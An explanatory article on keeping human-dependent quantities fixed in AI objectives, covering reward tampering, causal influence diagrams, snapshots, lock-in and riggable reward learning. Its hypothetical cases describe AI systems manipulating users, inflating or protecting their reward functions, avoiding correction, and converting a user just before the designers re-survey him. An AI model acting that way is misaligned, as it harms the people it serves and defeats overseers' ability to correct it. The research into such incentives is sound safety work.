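# Holding human-dependent quantities fixed in AI objectives: the constant-versus-variable principle and its limits

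## The principle and the problem it answers

The constant-versus-variable principle is a rule for writing AI objectives that depend on something from people, such as an instruction, rating, preference, belief or mood. An AI can maximize such an objective by serving people better as they are, or by changing them so that easier work scores just as well or better. Designers who follow the principle remove the second option by writing the human quantity into the objective as a constant, a value that stays the same whatever the AI does.

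Here, an objective is the quantity that designers build or train an AI system to make as large as possible. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation it may meet. Because a policy's results are uncertain, maximising the objective means choosing the available policy with the highest expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a policy as a function from what the AI observes to what it decides, and an optimal policy as any policy with the highest expected utility, where "utility" means the score.

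This procedure does not distinguish reward earned by serving a person well from reward earned by changing that person. Under the informal definition in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. The paper's example is a recommender system, which picks posts or videos for each user. It could have an incentive to make its users' behaviour more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged.

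### The Arbital entry

The principle comes from *User maximization* (2016), a one-paragraph article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. It appeared on Arbital, a wiki that hosted much of his work on the subject. If designers tell an AI to optimise some quantity X, and X includes an interaction with the user, then in his words "you've just told the AI to optimize the user". His example is an AI that chooses a policy to maximise the probability X that it carries out the user's instructions. If the instructions are a variable inside the formula for X, rather than a constant outside it, the designers have told the AI to get the user to give easier instructions.

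Yudkowsky presents this as a sub-principle of avoiding user manipulation. In *User manipulation*, he argues that the problem arises by default for any artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a goal whose pursuit involves its programmers or users. Unless somebody specifically prevents it, an AGI that aims to improve itself will also aim to keep its programmers from interfering. An AGI that takes instructions from users will forecast more success in futures where they give easier instructions.

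The shorter entry offers no remedy. Yudkowsky contrasts a variable with a constant and stops; he does not explain how to turn a living person's instruction into a constant, or which of the many things the person might have said the constant should be. He runs no experiment and proves no theorem either, so the entry's force rests on the logic of maximisation, which a pair of formulas makes plain. The objective he warns against is

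maximise over p: E[u(outcome(p), h(p))]

and the objective with the human term held constant is

maximise over p: E[u(outcome(p), h0)]

Here p is the policy, outcome(p) is what happens in the world under that policy, h is the human term, u is the rule that scores an outcome against the human term, and E is the expected value. The formulas differ only in the human term, which depends on p in the upper formula but not in the lower one. If an AI cannot affect what people say and want, h(p) equals h0 under every policy, and both formulas select the same behaviour. As the AI gains ways to affect these things, the behaviours they select diverge.

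A quantity that changes in ordinary life can still be a constant in this sense, as long as the AI's choice does not affect the value used in the objective. For example, a person's taste in music may drift for twenty years, but an objective can treat it as a constant by using the taste the person had on one particular day. Everitt and colleagues express the same condition in terms of probability, where a quantity that is not downstream of the AI's decision has the same distribution under every policy.

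A rule about the structure of an objective is attractive because it needs no definition of manipulation, and manipulation is hard to define. Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, reviews every approach he can think of for defining manipulation or related ideas precisely, and concludes that none helps much with the alignment problem he works on. The formulas avoid that difficulty, but neither distinguishes advice from trickery. A user who asks for something easier after hearing honest advice has also changed h. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes manipulation along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm), and the principle directly addresses only incentives.

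### Two errands

Suppose a user sends an AI assistant on one errand a day. Left alone, the user asks for a hard errand 80% of the time and an easy one 20% of the time. The assistant completes the hard errand with probability 0.60 and the easy one with probability 0.95, and it has time for only one. It can prompt the user beforehand, for example by remarking on how well the easy errand went last time, and a prompted user always asks for the easy errand. The assistant scores 1 if it completes the errand the objective counts as the target and 0 otherwise.

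Suppose first that the objective treats the request as a variable, so that the target is whatever the user actually asks for. An assistant that follows requests without prompting the user scores 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.48 + 0.19 = 0.67. An assistant that prompts is asked for the easy errand every time and scores 0.95, so a maximiser prompts. It carries out the user's instructions more reliably, but on four days out of five the user doesn't get the errand they would have asked for without prompting.

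Prompting no longer helps if the target is fixed as the request the user would have made unprompted. Keeping quiet still scores 0.67, because the user asks for the target and the assistant attempts it. If the assistant prompts, the user asks for the easy errand regardless of the target, so the assistant loses its only source of information about the target and has to guess. Its best guess is the hard errand, which is the target 80% of the time, for a score of 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. Guessing the easy errand scores 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19.

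| Policy | Target is the actual request | Target is the unprompted request |
|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet, then run the errand the user asks for | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Prompt, then run the easy errand | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Prompt, then run the hard errand | 0 | 0.48 |

So an assistant with a fixed target still has a reason to listen, worth 0.67 − 0.48 = 0.19 in this case. The word "constant" can misleadingly suggest a machine that takes its orders once and ignores any further input.

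The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Write q for the share of days on which the unprompted user asks for the hard errand, a for the chance of completing the hard errand and b for the chance of completing the easy one. With the request as a variable, prompting gains q(b − a), which is positive whenever the easy errand is easier and the user ever asks for the hard one. With the unprompted request as a constant, prompting loses whichever is smaller of qa and (1 − q)b. This loss is never negative, so prompting never helps, but the loss can be zero. If the user would ask for the hard errand every day (q = 1), the assistant learns nothing by listening, so prompting loses nothing and the objective gives the assistant no reason to prompt or to refrain.

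The example also assumes that somebody knows what the user would have said without a prompt. The assistant is scored against that unprompted request even on a day when it did prompt the user, and nobody heard the unprompted request on that day.

### Testing an objective with a causal diagram

Most real objectives are more complicated than two errands, and researchers have developed a way to check them by drawing causal influence diagrams, which show a decision problem as shapes and arrows. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses squares for the AI's decisions, diamonds for the score and circles for everything else. Its solid arrows run from causes to effects, and its dotted arrows show what the AI knows when it decides.

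The test is whether a path of arrows leads from the AI's decision to the human quantity and on to the score. *Agent Incentives* proves that this is the right test for what it calls an "instrumental control incentive". An AI has this incentive on a quantity if, under every optimal policy, the expected score would change if that quantity took the value it would have had under a different decision, while every other effect of the actual decision stayed the same. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* (2021) restates the definition as the question of what the agent is both interested in controlling and able to control.

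The two halves of that question correspond to two parts of the path. The part from the decision to the human quantity is the ability, and the part from there to the score is the interest. If either part is missing, the substitution doesn't change the score, so there is no incentive. Conversely, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) shows how to construct a case with an incentive for any diagram that has the whole path. In this case, each quantity along the path copies the one before it, so the decision reaches the score unchanged and the incentive must appear.

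When the request in the errand example is a variable, the assistant's prompt affects the request, which affects the score. Fixing the target to the unprompted request removes this path. In a diagram, the unprompted request still has an arrow into the score, but it is a constant because no arrow reaches it from anything the assistant does.

Prompting the user can still affect the score in one way, by changing what the assistant hears and therefore which errand it runs. According to Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, when a quantity can affect the score only through the AI's own later actions, the AI's only reason to influence that quantity is to make it more informative about something else. In the example, the assistant therefore has a reason not to prompt the user, since a prompted user's words carry no information about the target. In other settings, the AI could have a reason to influence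 the user, for instance by pressing them with questions until the answer is clear. A constant target removes the incentive to change what counts as success but leaves an incentive to find out what it is.

The test can rule out an incentive but cannot establish that one exists, because an arrow in the diagram means only that one thing can depend on another. It also doesn't help compare the strengths of two incentives. The test assumes that the designers know the causal relationships, and *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that such diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. The incentives it finds matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them.

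### Rewarding influence and having influence

An AI can change people without having an incentive to. Carey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a recommender that selects posts to maximise clicks. It has an incentive to shape users' opinions because posts affect what users think, and what they think affects the clicks. The researchers see little to be done about the first effect, so they stop changed opinions from affecting the reward. They do this by rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions would predict. The prediction has to leave out the effect of earlier posts, or the system would again have an incentive to shape opinions, so they suggest training the model on users who each saw a single post.

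Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, questioned how much this redesign achieves, and a commenter on their post gave an example in its favour. A recommender shows five links in sequence, and the user leaves the site at the first one they do not click. The user clicks a cat link with probability 50%. They click a panda link with probability 40%, but once they have read one panda post, they click every later panda link. Five panda links therefore produce 2 expected clicks and five cat links about 0.97, so a system rewarded for real clicks shows panda links, which changes the user's opinion of pandas. A system rewarded for clicks predicted from the user's original opinions shows cat links, because the prediction keeps every panda link at 40% and five of them then produce only about 0.66 expected clicks.

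The same commenter described a case where the redesign fails to protect the user. If every available post changes people's opinions, opinions will change whichever posts the system selects. A reply on behalf of the criticised paper accepted the general point that an AI with no incentive to control a quantity may still influence it as a side effect. The paper's term "control incentive" became "instrumental control incentive" to mark the difference. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses a separate term, "impact incentive", for a tendency to influence something, whether as a means to a higher score or as a by-product.

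The principle addresses influence that an AI uses as a means to its objective. How much this protects people depends on how much of the AI's influence occurs because the objective rewards it, and the diagram alone cannot show that.

### The person as judge and the person as someone affected

People can set the standard in an AI's objective, and they can also be part of what is measured against it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* separates these roles by writing the reward as R(S; Θ), where S is the state of the world and Θ is a set of parameters that determine which states count as good. A person's instructions and ratings shape Θ, while their health, knowledge and bank balance are part of S.

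The principle holds a person constant only as the judge of outcomes. An AI tutor teaching somebody French has to change that person, so an objective that held their French constant would be useless. In the formulas, the pupil's French is part of outcome(p), which varies with the policy in both lines. The human term, which should be held constant, is the pupil's wish to learn French or their view of what counts as speaking it well. If that term could vary, the tutor could do well by persuading the pupil that a few phrases are enough.

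The principle is hardest to apply to quantities that play both roles at once. A user's mood, for example, is part of their welfare and also affects the ratings they give. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes". A designer who wants users to be happier cannot remove mood from the objective altogether, but measuring happiness by likes lets the AI influence the users who are judging it.

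### Fixed and known

A constant's value can be unknown. In the errand example, the unprompted request is fixed because nothing the assistant does alters it, but the assistant does not know what it is until the user speaks. If the assistant prompts the user, the request becomes a variable, even though the assistant knows exactly what the user will ask for because it brought the request about.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues model an unknown constant as a hidden parameter. The parameter has an arrow into the reward and no arrow from any of the AI's actions. It also has no dotted arrow to those actions, because the AI does not observe its value and has to infer it from the states and rewards it has seen. Designers can therefore hold a human quantity constant without first finding out what it is, which is useful because people often cannot state what they want in advance. But designers must make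 sure that the AI's evidence bears on the constant itself. If an assistant takes a prompted request as a report of the unprompted one, it can in practice change its target by prompting, even though the target is formally fixed.

### Where the constant could come from

The formula does not specify the value of h0, and proposals for setting it differ widely. The simplest is to record a human judgement at one date and keep using that record. A second proposal uses the judgement people would have given had the AI followed some default policy, often doing nothing. It has a formal counterpart in uninfluenceable learning, where what the AI learns to value depends only on facts its actions cannot change. A third has the AI serve the conclusions that a model predicts people would reach after long deliberation. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* describes an approach that lets people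 change but trains the AI only on the part of its effect on the score that does not pass through that change. In assistance games, a family of models in which an AI helps a person whose goal it does not know, the constant is a preference behind the person's behaviour, and the behaviour is evidence about that preference. One objection to all of these proposals is that no neutral constant exists, because choosing the date, the default or the model of deliberation already favours one version of the person over another.

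## Fixing the goal at a moment in time

The simplest of these proposals uses a snapshot, a human judgement recorded before the AI acts. In the errand example, the user would write the day's request in a sealed note before the assistant says anything, and the designers would score the assistant against the note. Later prompting could still change what the user asks for aloud, but not the contents of the note.

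The strongest argument for this remedy is that an AI, however capable, cannot change a judgement people have already given. Designers also don't have to estimate what people would have said in hypothetical circumstances. In their study of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues compare designs that use the current version of a quantity with designs that use a hidden quantity outside the AI's influence. They judge the hidden quantity harder to specify and more demanding to optimise. Using the current version has a different drawback, which they call time-inconsistency, because what the AI aims at now may conflict with what it aims at later.

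### Planning with the current reward function

A reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer, and people may update it while the AI is running, so its settings Θ and the world state S each need a subscript for the time. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which learns to collect as much reward as it can, chooses its action at time k to maximise the expected value of

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)

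where m is the last step. Each future state gets its score from whichever settings are in force when it arrives, so the agent can raise the total by changing the settings. Jürgen Schmidhuber met this problem in 2007 while designing machines that could rewrite their own source code. Everitt and colleagues call his solution current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. At time k, the agent does the following:

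1. It reads the settings Θ_k that are in force now.
2. It simulates the states that would follow from each plan open to it.
3. It scores every simulated state with Θ_k, including states in the distant future, so that the total becomes R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k).
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, then starts again at time k+1 with the settings in force at that point.

The action at time k cannot change Θ_k, which is already set. But the simulation in step 2 requires an assumption about the agent's later actions, which will follow whatever settings it has then. A "TI-ignoring" agent (TI for time-inconsistency) simulates the future as if it would keep choosing actions by Θ_k until the end. A "TI-considering" agent predicts that it will switch to the new settings whenever they change. A future self with different settings will usually do worse by the standard of Θ_k, so the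 TI-considering agent has a reason to stop anyone from changing its settings. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would protect their goals for this reason.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial settings mistakenly reward rocks and penalise diamonds. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also step on two other squares that flip the settings directly.

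| Agent | Settings used to score the future | Expected later behaviour | Best policy on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Those in force at each future step | Follows later settings | Makes both objects valuable and collects both |
| TI-considering | Those in force now | Follows later settings | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Those in force now | Follows today's settings | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |

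Holding the reward function fixed during planning removes the incentive to inflate it, but only the TI-ignoring agent also accepts correction. This agent has no reason to seek or avoid correction, so on the grid it makes no detour around the user. It may also waste effort, for instance by moving rocks into the goal area and later clearing them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues do not declare either version better in general. The choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

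The result for TI-ignoring agents assumes that the reward function scores only states of the world and that it is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the settings, an agent might gain by changing them to convince those people that it will cooperate. The claim that TI-considering agents will only ever preserve the function needs the further assumption that the settings carry no information about how the world works. Without it, an agent might alter its settings because the user's reaction would reveal something useful.

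### Learning the values first

Designers can also separate learning from acting altogether by training a reward model on people's judgements, freezing it, and then training the AI to maximise its scores. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting objective "initial reward", one of eight it compares. This objective adds up the scores the person would have given each step at the start, written R_θ0. Here θ0 is the person's "cognitive state" at that time, meaning whatever affects their evaluations, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. Later users can't change a frozen model, but if it has learned to score flattery highly, it will keep doing so.

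Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives a detailed version of this approach, partly because of a flaw in his earlier work. In 2001 he had proposed that AI learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that this recognition reinforce its behaviour. He later saw that such an AI might alter people so that they expressed more happiness, which he calls corrupting the reward generator. In his illustration, an AI first earns its reward by doing useful work for a man and then performs brain surgery on him, after which it gets the reward whether it helps him or not.

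In the first stage of Hibbard's two-stage remedy, one system builds a model of human society from a record of people's lives and conversations, without itself acting on the world. Separate assistants hold the conversations, each with one person, so none acquires a model of society as a whole. Hibbard proves that the modeling system cannot improve its score by reporting a false model, because the score depends only on events before the report.

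A second system then acts, using the model to work out what people value. The function v(d, s, t) gives the value that person d, as they are at time s, places on their situation at time t. Hibbard's objective uses v(d, now, t), so that people as they are now judge the future. The more obvious objective, an average of v(d, t, t) over everybody, would have people judge each future as they will be when it arrives, and the AI could then raise its score by altering them. Nobody can ask a living person to judge a billion possible futures, so the AI uses its model of the person instead. The simulated present-day person explores a visual and audio reconstruction of the simulated future and gives it a value between 0 and 1. Hibbard also fixes the list of people whose values count, because otherwise the AI could create new people who were easier to please.

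This prevents the brain surgery, because the patient as he is today would presumably give a low value to a future in which the AI had operated on him to secure its reward. But it works only as well as the model and the reconstruction. Hibbard concedes that visualising a future is less accurate than living in it, and his argument assumes that the AI can accurately predict both the world and people's values.

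### Fixed reference outcomes

An objective can hold a whole outcome fixed as a point of comparison, as well as the judge. Impact measures work this way. They subtract a penalty from the AI's task score according to how far the world ends up from some baseline:

task score − λ × distance(outcome(p), baseline)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the distance includes people's opinions or preferences, the penalty discourages the AI from changing them, and much then depends on the baseline.

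The easiest baseline to record is the starting state. Suppose a reader's interest in politics is 2 on a ten-point scale today and would rise to 5 within a year without the AI's influence. If the AI leaves the reader alone, it receives a penalty for a distance of 3 points, but if it keeps the reader's interest at 2, it receives none. A penalty meant to discourage influence therefore gives the AI a reason to prevent a change that would have happened anyway.

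Using the outcome of inaction as the baseline solves this problem, because the baseline is then 5 and leaving the reader alone incurs no penalty. Carroll and colleagues similarly define influence as any departure from how a person's evaluations would have developed had the AI done nothing. But a penalty of this kind can reward an AI for undoing its own good results. For example, an assistant might have the task of getting a nervous user to one dental appointment. The user goes, and is no longer afraid of dentists. The fear would have remained without the assistant, so the assistant can reduce its penalty by frightening the user again after the appointment. Turning the penalty into a strict ban on changing how people's evaluations develop leaves very little for the AI to do. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy that satisfies the ban is to do nothing.

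Inaction can also be hard to define. A recommender has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues use as the default whatever an upvote-based system would show, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

A third option is to recompute the baseline at every step as the outcome that would follow if the AI stopped acting at that moment. The assistant then has no reason to restore the user's fear, because the user's new confidence is already part of the baseline. But the baseline also includes any harmful influence the AI has had. If the AI pushed the reader's interest in politics up to 8 yesterday, it was penalized once, and today's baseline starts from 8. Reversing the push would now incur a second penalty. The baseline has become a variable again, since it depends on what the AI did earlier.

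### Which date, and whose preferences

Every version of the snapshot gives one moment authority over later ones. Wei Dai, in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, shows how an AI might choose that moment itself. His starting point is preference utilitarianism, the moral view that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies people's preferences. In 2007 a forum user had asked whether, on this view, it would be much easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe. Dai turns the question into a sequence of three utility functions for a superintelligent AI:

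- U adds up how well a history of the world satisfies everybody who exists in that history. An AI with this function might kill everyone and create people who are easier to satisfy, or persuade the living to be content with things as they are.
- U′ counts only the people who exist when the AI makes its decision. This removes the incentive to replace people, but the function changes as people are born and die.
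- U″ counts only the people who existed at a fixed time T0. An AI that starts with U′ and can modify itself would notice that, by its present standard, its future decisions will be better if it keeps serving the people who exist now. It therefore rewrites itself to use U″, with T0 set to the moment of the rewriting.

Dai's AI is what Everitt and colleagues call TI-considering, because it predicts that its goal will change and acts to prevent that. One commenter replied that only a badly programmed AI would make the switch, because U′ and U″ are different functions of time and give different totals for the same future. That is correct if the AI adds up the satisfaction of whoever is alive at each future moment. But then the AI's actions affect whose preferences count later, so it again has an incentive to create easily satisfied people. Another commenter proposed an AI that counts its effect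 on people's current preferences and ignores the changes it causes in those preferences. When asked what would stop this AI from immediately rewriting itself to serve current preferences permanently, he admitted that the idea didn't work as he had hoped.

Dai doubts that a utilitarian should accept the last step, in which people who happen to be alive "at some arbitrary point in time" shape the whole future. Some replies defend the fixed date by arguing that people alive now already care about their descendants, so an AI that served them would also serve future people to that extent. This is true, but it makes the interests of future people depend on the present generation's generosity. In the same discussion, a commenter called Robin warns that once designers exclude possible and future people, they have no principle to stop them from excluding animals, and eventually everyone except themselves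 and their friends.

The one legitimate reason to fix the goal at a particular date is that the AI had not yet influenced anyone. This supports any date before the AI began to act, but not the moment when an AI already at work finds that it can rewrite itself. It also doesn't imply that people were wiser on the chosen date than they would be ten years later.

### Lock-in

If the snapshot never changes, people may outgrow it. Writers on advanced AI have used "value lock-in" for the risk that a whole society gets stuck with its present values. Carroll and colleagues apply the idea to a single person whom an AI system keeps "unnaturally" in one state of mind. In one example, designers train a therapy chatbot on a reward model of a user called Charlie. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought when the designers trained the model, the chatbot may keep encouraging them even though he would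 otherwise have come to question them.

The example of Bob shows both the value and the weakness of a snapshot. At each step, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates being left alone at −100 and seeing the theories at 100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him whenever it plans three or more steps ahead, because the later scores of 100 outweigh the initial −100. A system that uses a snapshot of the natural Bob's ratings never shows him a conspiracy theory.

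If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the designers took the snapshot, the best policy under his recorded ratings is to show him conspiracy theories at every step. If he somehow returned to his natural state and disliked them, the system would convert him back, because it would still be using the old ratings. The snapshot preserves whichever preferences the designers happened to record, and the calculation is equally valid whether or not Bob was a conspiracy theorist at the time.

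A frozen standard can also give an AI a reason to prevent people from changing, even when the change would be harmless. Carroll and colleagues describe a robot that helps a person in a cooking game. At first the person enjoys only delivering finished dishes, but they would come to enjoy handling onions after trying it. They would then spend less time delivering dishes, which would lower the score under their original preference. The robot therefore has a reason to stop the person from putting even one onion in a pot, including when that onion would help them both in the game. Although the robot cannot change the standard, the person's later tastes still affect the score because they affect what the person does.

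### How an old preference can push a person away from it

Lock-in keeps the person close to the recorded preference. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which serving the recorded preference drives the person away from it. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. Left to himself, he does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he lives as a poet, he finds that he dislikes it. An assistant that maximises his initial preference pushes him into poetry and keeps encouraging him to stay there, which loses him 10 points per step by his own later judgement.

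One could defend the assistant, since Derek said he wanted to be a poet even at the expense of his happiness, and people sometimes thank a friend who held them to an ambition. But the case also refutes the narrower claim that an AI scored by a person's initial preferences has no reason to change their later ones. The best policy under Derek's initial preference changes his later preferences, because he can become a poet only by living a life that turns him against being one.

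Carroll and colleagues give a second example, which they admit is less plausible but which shows the mechanism more clearly. A man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he wants, so he drinks one. By making him anxious about dehydration, an AI can persuade him to want three units, so that he drinks the two he originally wanted. His score rises from −1 to 0 by his original standard, but it is −5 by his new standard, which counts both the anxiety and the missed target.

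### Retaking the snapshot

Designers could respond to all these cases by taking new snapshots, and Hibbard insists that they should. He asks whether anybody would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and proposes that the AI relearn people's values at intervals, perhaps at every step. He accepts that this carries risks but thinks a badly outdated goal would be worse. He also proves that, under certain conditions, an AI that maximises a utility function will not choose to replace it. Updates therefore have to be built into the AI's design and take effect whether or not they serve its current goal.

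If the AI takes account of future snapshots when it plans, however, the snapshot becomes a variable. Bob's ratings can be used to work out how strong the incentive would be. Suppose the designers record his ratings at the start and again after n steps, and the AI maximises its total over 2n steps, each scored by the latest record. If it leaves him alone throughout, it earns 10 per step, or 20n in all. Alternatively, it can leave him alone until the last step before the second snapshot, show him one conspiracy theory at a cost of 100, and then show him more for the rest of the time at 100 per step. This earns

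10(n − 1) − 100 + 100n = 110n − 110

which is 90n − 110 more than leaving him alone. With ten steps between snapshots, the totals are 990 and 200. The AI behaves perfectly by the natural Bob's standard for nine steps and converts him just before the designers ask again.

An AI that ignores future snapshots, like the TI-ignoring agent, gains nothing from this trick. It also has no reason to resist the next snapshot, whereas an AI that foresaw the change but still scored the future by today's record would have one. This is probably the best form of the proposal, but the AI will still affect people between snapshots, and the next snapshot will include those effects. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining the reward model may not help a person who is already locked in, since Bob the conspiracy theorist will ask for more conspiracy theories. Designers can record a person's judgement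 free of the AI's influence only before the AI starts work. After that, they have to estimate what the person would have said without the AI.

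## Using the judgement people would have given without the AI

An objective can use that estimate directly as its target. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, explain the idea with three instructions that designers might give a new agent:

- Maximise the reward function that somebody put in this envelope an hour ago.
- Maximise the reward function that the envelope will contain an hour from now.
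- Maximise the reward function that the envelope would have contained an hour from now if the agent had stayed switched off.

The instruction about the past refers to something already fixed, so the agent cannot change its target. Under the instruction about the future, the agent can write down whichever reward function is easiest to satisfy and put it in the envelope itself. It can do the same under the hypothetical instruction but gains nothing, because its note is not evidence of what people would have written without the agent.

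The hypothetical envelope improves on the snapshot by letting people keep thinking until the hour is up, so the target includes every change of mind they would have had anyway. If Charlie would have come to question his unhealthy patterns of thought on his own, a chatbot with this target would have no reason to keep encouraging them. The disadvantage is that nobody can ever open the envelope. Everitt and colleagues compare the design with a 2014 suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which people write down their values in a hidden envelope and the AI uses any evidence it can find to work out what they wrote. Bostrom's note exists, but the hypothetical one is never written, so its contents have to be defined before an AI can be right or wrong about them.

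### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues study agents that learn online, meaning they act on a reward function while still learning what it is. Such an agent can affect the people it is learning from. Armstrong and colleagues describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) it gives to each reward function R after each complete history h of the agent's actions and observations. This definition is broad enough to include an agent that writes its own reward function, so further conditions are needed to distinguish learning a goal from choosing one.

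The paper's running example is a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" (reward function R_B) and 1 if it is "doctor" (R_D). Whether the child learns anything from asking depends on what the child already believes about the parents.

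| The child's belief before asking | Effect of choosing one parent over the other | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | May change the career, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the career | Riggable |

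A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on which world the agent is in. Formally, there must be a probability P(R | w) for each reward function R in each possible world w, such that for every history h

P(R | h) = Σ_w P(R | w) × P(w | h)

The history can affect the reward function only through P(w | h), the agent's belief about which world it is in. The example of the child whose parents agree meets this condition. Both parents say "banker" in one possible world and "doctor" in the other, so asking either parent reveals which world the child is in.

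Unriggability is a weaker condition. It requires only that the agent cannot shift the learned reward function on average. For every policy p, the average

Σ_h P(h | p) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R

must come out the same, both at the start and from any point partway through a history. If the parents answer independently, the average is (R_B + R_D)/2 whichever parent the child asks. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the average is R_B for one choice and R_D for the other. The child is then choosing a career by choosing whom to ask.

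Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Substituting the formula for P(R | h) into the average leaves the policy only in Σ_h P(h | p) × P(w | h), the agent's expected final belief in world w. Nobody can plan to gather evidence that will on average favour one conclusion, so this sum always equals P(w), the agent's current belief, and the average does not depend on the policy.

The reverse doesn't hold, as the child with independent parents shows. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother hears "banker" and becomes certain of R_B without ruling this world out, so R_B must be right in it. A child who asks the father hears "doctor" and becomes certain of R_D, also without ruling this world out, so R_D must be right in it too. The career therefore depends on which parent the child asks, rather than on any fact about this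 world.

### What can go wrong

A riggable process can lead an agent to accept a result that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother loses 1 point under both reward functions. Asking her yields 10 − 1 = 9 under R_B, and asking the father yields 1 under R_D, so a child who maximises the learned reward asks the mother. But asking the father would have scored higher under both functions, with 10 instead of 9 under R_B and 1 instead of 0 under R_D.

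Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it, and that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy do it. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another in a way that preserves weighted averages, so the structure of the learning stays the same. A riggable process may therefore be harmless with its current reward functions. For example, without the extra penalty, the child loses nothing by asking the mother. But designers use online learning because they don't know in advance what the reward functions should be, so they can't count on them being harmless.

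Unriggable processes have their own problems, which the paper illustrates with a game of chess. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent scores 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the reward functions without swapping sides, so that it scores when its opponent wins. With or without the swap, the agent has a 50% chance of ending up with the reward for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game deliberately is much easier than winning one, so the agent makes the swap and then loses. The average does not reflect this because the swap changes only which reward function goes with which side, not the odds of getting each one.

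Armstrong and colleagues also show a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, provided that the set of possible worlds is large enough. The construction can require odd reward functions. For the child with independent parents, it assigns 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D to the world where both parents say "banker" and an equal mixture of R_B and R_D to each world where they disagree. This gives the correct averages, although neither parent ever recommends 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D.

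Because the averages are the same, the best behaviour is also the same. Applied to the chess game, the theorem gives an uninfluenceable process under which the agent still loses on purpose. The condition is therefore useful only if the reward functions it selects among are ones the designers meant. It also restricts only how the agent learns and leaves open what the reward function measures. If the right reward function in every world is the number of times a teacher smiles, the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong incentive to make the teacher smile by any available means.

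### Building the target from a reference policy

Armstrong and colleagues give a method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Designers choose a reference policy p0 and define the right reward function in each world by

P(R | w) = Σ_h P(h | p0, w) × P(R | h)

For each world the agent might be in, the calculation finds the histories that would follow if the agent acted on p0, then averages the conclusions the original learning process would reach from them. The agent's real history then matters only as evidence about which world it is in. If p0 is "ask the mother", the right career is whatever the mother would say, even for a child who asks the father. In the errand example, p0 is keeping quiet, and the formula gives the unprompted request.

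The reference policy need not be a good way to behave. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. It gains a point for each drink it serves to a guest with a wristband and loses a point for each drink it serves to a guest without one. It also loses a point each time it asks for identification. A human checks 1% of the remaining guests, and the robot loses a point for each wrong wristband decision the human catches. The robot gets the highest score by giving everyone a wristband so that it can serve everyone a drink.

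To prevent this, the researchers replace "the guest has a wristband" in the reward for drinks with "the guest would have a wristband if the robot always checked identification". The robot never has to follow this policy, which would be a poor one, with an expected score of −1 under the original reward. The policy only defines the new condition, which is met if the guest is old enough. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults.

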